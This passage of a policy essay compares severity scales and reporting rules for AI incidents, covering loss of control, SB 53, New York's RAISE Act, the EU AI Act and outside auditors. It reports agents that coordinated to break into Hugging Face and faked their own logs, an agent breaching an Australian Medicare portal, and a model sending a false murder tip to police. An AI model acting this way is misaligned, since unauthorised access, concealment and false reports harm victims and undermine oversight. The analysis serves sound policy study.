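In a 2024 paper on terminology, the OECD tried to cover more kinds of harm by describing them in words. An "AI incident" is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An incident is "serious" if, for example, somebody dies. An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so the scheme also covers near misses.

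Under the OECD's terms, the hospital attack would be a serious incident, and perhaps a disaster if the region's other hospitals couldn't take the patients. Testing whether a community can cope has merit, because it reflects why large disasters are worse than many small ones. But the result depends on the place, since a big city could absorb the loss of eight hospitals that would leave a rural state with almost none. Because the terms have no numbers, two governments could also apply them in good faith to the same event and disagree.

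Stix and colleagues used money instead. They reviewed 130 works on advanced AI, found 40 scenarios of lost control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They then divided the range into three degrees:

- "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion.
- "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but possible.
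- "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The $1.4 billion comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which set thresholds of $1 billion for cyberattacks on data and $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues chose the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation. That choice matters for the hospital attack, which at $700 million would be a national-level event if officials treated it as an attack on infrastructure, but not if they treated it as an attack on data. On the Apollo scale it would be only a Deviation, which is too mild a label for 12 deaths.

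The researchers also used the same dollar estimate to measure both severity and persistence (how difficult the harm is to stop once it has started), so the second axis of their graph adds no information. Longer blackouts and recessions do tend to cost more, but the agent that escapes and does nothing for a month should score low on severity and high on persistence, and their graph can't show that combination.

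The middle class is also extremely wide, running from $1.4 billion to around $550 trillion, the figure they used for extinction. Its upper end is almost 400,000 times its lower end. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost $30 billion, so none of them tests whether the lower boundary is sensible.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their boundaries are inexact and that money is an imperfect proxy. They suggest that later researchers might score each affected person from 0 to 1 by the damage to their health. They left out the gradual disempowerment of humans because it is too uncertain. Of their 40 scenarios, 28 dropped out because nobody could put a price on them, and the harms that most need a new kind of scale are probably among those 28.

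The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, has published a newer scale that depends less on cost. Its five levels of loss of control are intended to show policymakers when to intervene. IST's *Q&A* (2026) explains that Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether people can still reverse what has happened. At Level 3, several warning signs may have appeared together, but the operator can correct the problem. At Level 4, the operator begins to lose that ability, and the system may be hiding its actions or working against its safeguards.

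Reversibility is a better test than cost for an agent that has escaped and done nothing yet. But it is hard to judge at the time, because a system that conceals its actions may seem back under control. It is also a poor measure of how many people were hurt. Operators might switch off the hospital agent within an hour, and its behaviour would then count as entirely reversible despite the 12 deaths.

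Nuclear regulators use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7 and covers both harm and near misses. An event can reach Level 3 without any release of radiation if enough of the plant's protective layers have failed. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Nobody was hurt, but the event was still rated Level 3. An AI version of the scale would need an agreed list of protective layers like the one nuclear plants have, and most AI developers don't have one.

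### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, without any person telling them to. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack.

Hugging Face, the victim, gave its first count of the harm in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. It said that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that it had found no tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. A later tally by Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, lists five customer datasets, internal credentials, one database, some clusters of computers and some code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had reached users, but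 Dubach cautions that this doesn't prove the agents couldn't have made one.

Few of the schemes would register this outcome.

| Scheme | Result |
|---|---|
| US military standard | Depends only on the cost; "critical" from $1 million, "marginal" from $100,000 |
| Aircraft certification | No counterpart, since nobody's safety was affected |
| British and Dutch lines | Nothing to plot, with no deaths |
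| US terrorism insurance | Fails the test of motive, whatever the loss |
| California's SB 53 | Not reportable, according to state officials |
| OECD terms | Probably an incident, but not a serious one |
| Apollo Research's degrees | Deviation |
| IST's levels | Arguably Level 3, with some signs of Level 4 |

The IST result is uncertain because the evidence is mixed. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, so the damage was largely reversible. But the agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, and concealment is one of the signs of Level 4.

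At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in July. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require death, injury or the large-scale harm in the definition of catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met some of these conditions, but that the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest to show. They also point out that officials would often need a report to tell whether the conditions for one had been met.

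Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That is plausible, because the bill's definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, with no minimum number of casualties. But the developer would have had to report the behaviour only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed that it had to report.

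Others judged the break-in to be far more serious than the damage it did. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation, and *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls the incident a "massive" data breach, which is surprising given that it involved five customer datasets. One of the outside investigators called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *the hugging face attack surprised me*. The investigator has the better argument for treating it as grave, because it is based on what the agents proved able and willing to do. Similarly, the hole at Davis-Besse was alarming because so little metal was left.

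OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state also sued the company on November 16 (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The lawsuit partly supports the view that ordinary law can handle harms below the threshold. But it came four months after the break-in, and it happened because OpenAI had chosen to disclose its role. A developer that didn't disclose a similar event might never be sued.

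*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more consequential. Mission Local reports that AI systems at Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either. Replacing the single-incident rule with a running total of casualties would not have changed that, because break-ins that hurt nobody don't add to the total. Each one would, however, have added to a count of failed safeguards.

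## Who should decide that a line has been crossed, and when?

Counting failed safeguards requires someone to notice each failure, judge how serious it is and report it to an authority. AI developers now do nearly all of this themselves, and they are usually the only ones who judge whether their own model has crossed a legal line. Older fields divide the work in several ways, which tend to fail differently.

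| Practice | Who classifies | When | Who else can change the result | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification | The manufacturer | Before approval | The regulator | Optimism |
| US military standard | The programme office | Before anyone is exposed | The official who must accept the risk | Delay in repairs |
| US terrorism insurance | The Treasury Secretary | After the event | Nobody | Reluctance to decide |
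| UK cyber scale | An independent committee | Weeks after the event | Nobody outside the committee | Poor data |

A manufacturer knows its design better than anyone, but a lower severity class can save it an expensive redesign. The manufacturer also has to predict how an accident would unfold, which leaves room for convenient assumptions, such as those Boeing made about how pilots would respond to a fault in the 737 MAX. A regulator can reject the classification, but it works largely from the manufacturer's analysis.

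The military process requires a named official to sign for each risk, which makes people careful. But because the score also determines who signs, a programme manager can avoid awkward questions from a superior by rating a serious risk as medium. Senior officials can be tempted to accept a high risk now in exchange for a repair later.

A minister who decides after the event can use facts instead of predictions, but also faces pressure from voters. Certifying an attack can commit public money, and refusing can look like an insult to the victims. The easiest course is often to say nothing, as the US Treasury did after the Boston Marathon bombing. An independent body such as the Cyber Monitoring Centre has less to lose from an unpopular answer, but the company with the best information may not share it.

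An underestimated loss is easier to correct than an underestimated hazard. A committee can publish a better loss figure and an insurer can pay the difference, but a manufacturer may not discover its mistake until there is a crash. Outside checks are therefore more important for early judgments about hazards than for later ones about losses, although the early judgments are also harder for an outsider to make.

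### What AI developers must report

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires four kinds of "critical safety incident" to be reported, and two of them start far below the law's catastrophic line. A single bodily injury is enough if it results from the developer losing control of a frontier model, or from someone stealing or tampering with the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The other two kinds are harm from a catastrophic risk and certain deception of the developer by its model. The deception is reportable even if nobody is injured.

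New York adopted the same four kinds of incident, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, but set a shorter reporting deadline. The European Union's AI Act instead requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. These include a death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, violations of fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines in days for providers that sign it.

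| Rules | Least harm that can require a report | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | One bodily injury, or none for certain kinds of deception | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to one person, or serious harm of another listed kind | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office |

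Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The EU code allows less time to report a blackout than a death, presumably because a failing power grid can get worse while officials wait for the report.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and injures someone on June 1. The developer's engineers see the logs on June 5, but its safety team doesn't conclude until July 1 that it had lost control of the agent. California's 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", so the developer could argue that its report isn't due until July 16. New York's 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred,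 so if the logs were clear enough, the report would be due on June 8.

New York's rule removes the advantage of a slow internal review. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California's vetoed SB 1047 also had a 72-hour deadline, which legislators lengthened in SB 53. But neither state's deadline starts until the developer finds a possible incident, and a developer that looks less carefully will find fewer of them.

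### Whether anyone can overrule the developer

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports that developers send it. The Act doesn't explicitly allow the office to reclassify an event that a developer has judged too minor to report. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to report, and a court could then decide that the developer had misjudged the event. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

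Somebody outside the company first has to learn about the event. The Act helps by letting the public file reports and by protecting employees who manage these risks if they tell the attorney general about a violation. But it exempts incident reports from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the legislature and governor will receive a yearly report of anonymised, combined information, which won't let a researcher check whether two companies would classify the same event the same way.

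New York's regulator has somewhat more power, because it can write rules on how the law works, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The European Commission has more still. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from a provider, test a model itself and order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission hears about an incident, it therefore doesn't have to accept the company's opinion that the incident was minor.

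### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's internal agents broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) lists the dates in Australian time, based on documents that a minister later released to parliament.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
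|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent retrieved public and non-public data | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff saw the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirmed the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |

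The direct harm was small. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Officials closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. But they were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on September 22, more than three months after the breach.

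A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, and no deadline would have applied during that time. It took at least another 29 days to tell the agency. The last nine days of delay were within the government, and began when OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised this way of notifying a government. A legal duty to report to a named office would have helped with this part of the delay too.

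Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said it had since learned to inform people even when it has only partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Incomplete facts are a good reason to delay a severity rating but not a warning, because Services Australia could have closed the portal without knowing why the agent had entered it.

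Government agencies can also be slow to report their own incidents. Auditors found that Services Australia had been slow to tell the privacy regulator about its data breaches, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Of 165 notifiable breaches over seven financial years, it reported 117 at least 50 days after becoming aware of them. The agency has no product to sell, yet it was often slower than OpenAI had been after recording the Medicare breach, which suggests that commercial interest is only part of the explanation. Embarrassment and slow internal procedures may be enough to delay a report.

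### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on October 7, a date that CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and established that nobody had forwarded it to them.

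Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on this and similar incidents, some of which involved other government websites. The company rated the incidents as having "minimal real-world impact" and considered them significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier. It also notified each agency involved and briefed the White House.

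The rating fairly describes what happened, but it partly reflects luck. The tip did no harm because it ended up as spam, which Anthropic didn't control. If it had reached a detective, the police might have spent days on a false lead or questioned an innocent person. The police department responded that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", which is a reason to care about false tips even when they do no damage. A developer that rates its own incidents by their outcome will tend to leave out this concern, because its own work doesn't depend on the tips.

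On the known facts, the state laws would not have required the companies to report either event, even if both had happened in California, because nobody was hurt. The companies disclosed them anyway, which counts in favour of self-reporting. But the two cases can't show how often companies stay silent, because outsiders rarely hear about events that a developer keeps to itself. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

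### The case for leaving classification to developers

The strongest argument for letting developers decide is that they have access to the records. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour by its models, using around 7,000 specialised chips and spending more than $500,000 a day, Information Age reports. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents. No state emergency office could run such a search. California's maximum penalty for an unreported incident is less than OpenAI was spending on the search every two days.

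Developers also have the expertise to interpret what they find. An outsider who reads that an agent "worked around a restriction" may be unable to tell a harmless retry from an attempt to escape. Developers can also stop a dangerous agent within minutes, whereas a regulator may need longer than that to obtain the logs.

However, this mainly supports letting developers find incidents and respond to them. Once a developer has established that an agent entered a government computer, took certain files and injured nobody, an outsider can rate the event without access to 7,000 chips. The argument for relying on developers' expertise is stronger before release, when the question is what a model could do and much of the evidence comes from tests the developer designed.

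### The case for independent classification

The June 2025 essay *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* argues that companies should not be the only ones deciding what is safe enough. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, support this with the same comparison to food and medicines that Behrens and Özcan make. In one of their examples, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google had set the threshold, decided that the model had passed it, and chosen what to do next.

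In this example, nobody but Google was in a position to catch a mistake. That doesn't show Google's judgment was wrong, and a company determined to hide a bad result probably wouldn't have published this one. But a developer that finds its model has crossed a line may have to delay a release while its competitors go ahead, so it has a financial reason to decide each doubtful case in its own favour. Staff may do this without being dishonest, by asking for another test whenever a result looks bad and accepting the first result that looks good.

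Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society groups to help set thresholds as well as check them. That would address the conflict of interest, but it could reproduce the problems in the last two rows of the first table. A public body may hesitate to stop a popular product, and an academic panel may have only the data the company provides.

### The move towards outside auditors

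Two recent measures would bring in outside auditors but still let developers decide first whether a line has been crossed. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described its law in July 2026 as the first in any state to do so. Reuters reported the same month that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, under a voluntary national accord with the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may be in place before they have an agreed standard to audit against.

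An annual audit comes too late to correct a report that was due in 72 hours, but it can reveal a habit of classifying events too low. Suppose a developer logged 1,000 unusual events in a year and reported none of them, and an auditor picks 60 at random to classify again. If the developer wrongly dismissed one event in 20, the auditor has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake (1 - 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954). If it wrongly dismissed only one of the 1,000, the chance is 6 percent, and that event could be the most serious of the year. So auditors should also examine every event of certain kinds, such as those where an agent entered someone else's computer.

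The company usually chooses and pays its auditor, which brings back some of the conflict of interest. Newman and colleagues similarly object that the AI industry's joint safety initiatives aren't clearly independent, because leading developers provide nearly all the money. New York's own programme partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to pay shares of the regulator's costs without letting them switch to a more lenient regulator.

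### What each arrangement would need

Developers could classify incidents reliably only if the rules left them less to judge. US aircraft operators must immediately notify the NTSB, the accident investigator, of certain events, including a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. They don't have to judge whether the event was nearly a catastrophe. A comparable AI list might include any case where a model entered a computer system without permission or sent false information to a public authority. Both of the 2026 cases would have qualified as soon as the developer found them.

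A list like this would produce more reports, most of them about events that did little damage. OpenAI's hundred or so notifications suggest that a small office could manage the volume, although that figure comes from one company whose search was still going on. The deadline would have to run from the first reasonable suspicion, as it can in New York, and developers would have to keep their logs long enough for someone else to check. They would also need some protection for honest early reports that turned out to be wrong, or their lawyers would advise them to wait until they were certain.

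An independent classifier would need the power to demand those logs, since the Cyber Monitoring Centre's experience with Jaguar Land Rover shows how much time outsiders can spend estimating what a company already knows. It would also need engineers who can read the logs, at salaries that compete with those the developers pay. And it would need a deadline for a provisional rating, which it could revise as better evidence arrived, so that the people affected could protect themselves before the final rating.

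OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Their support would mean more if they also backed a rule letting someone else decide that an incident was worse than they had said.
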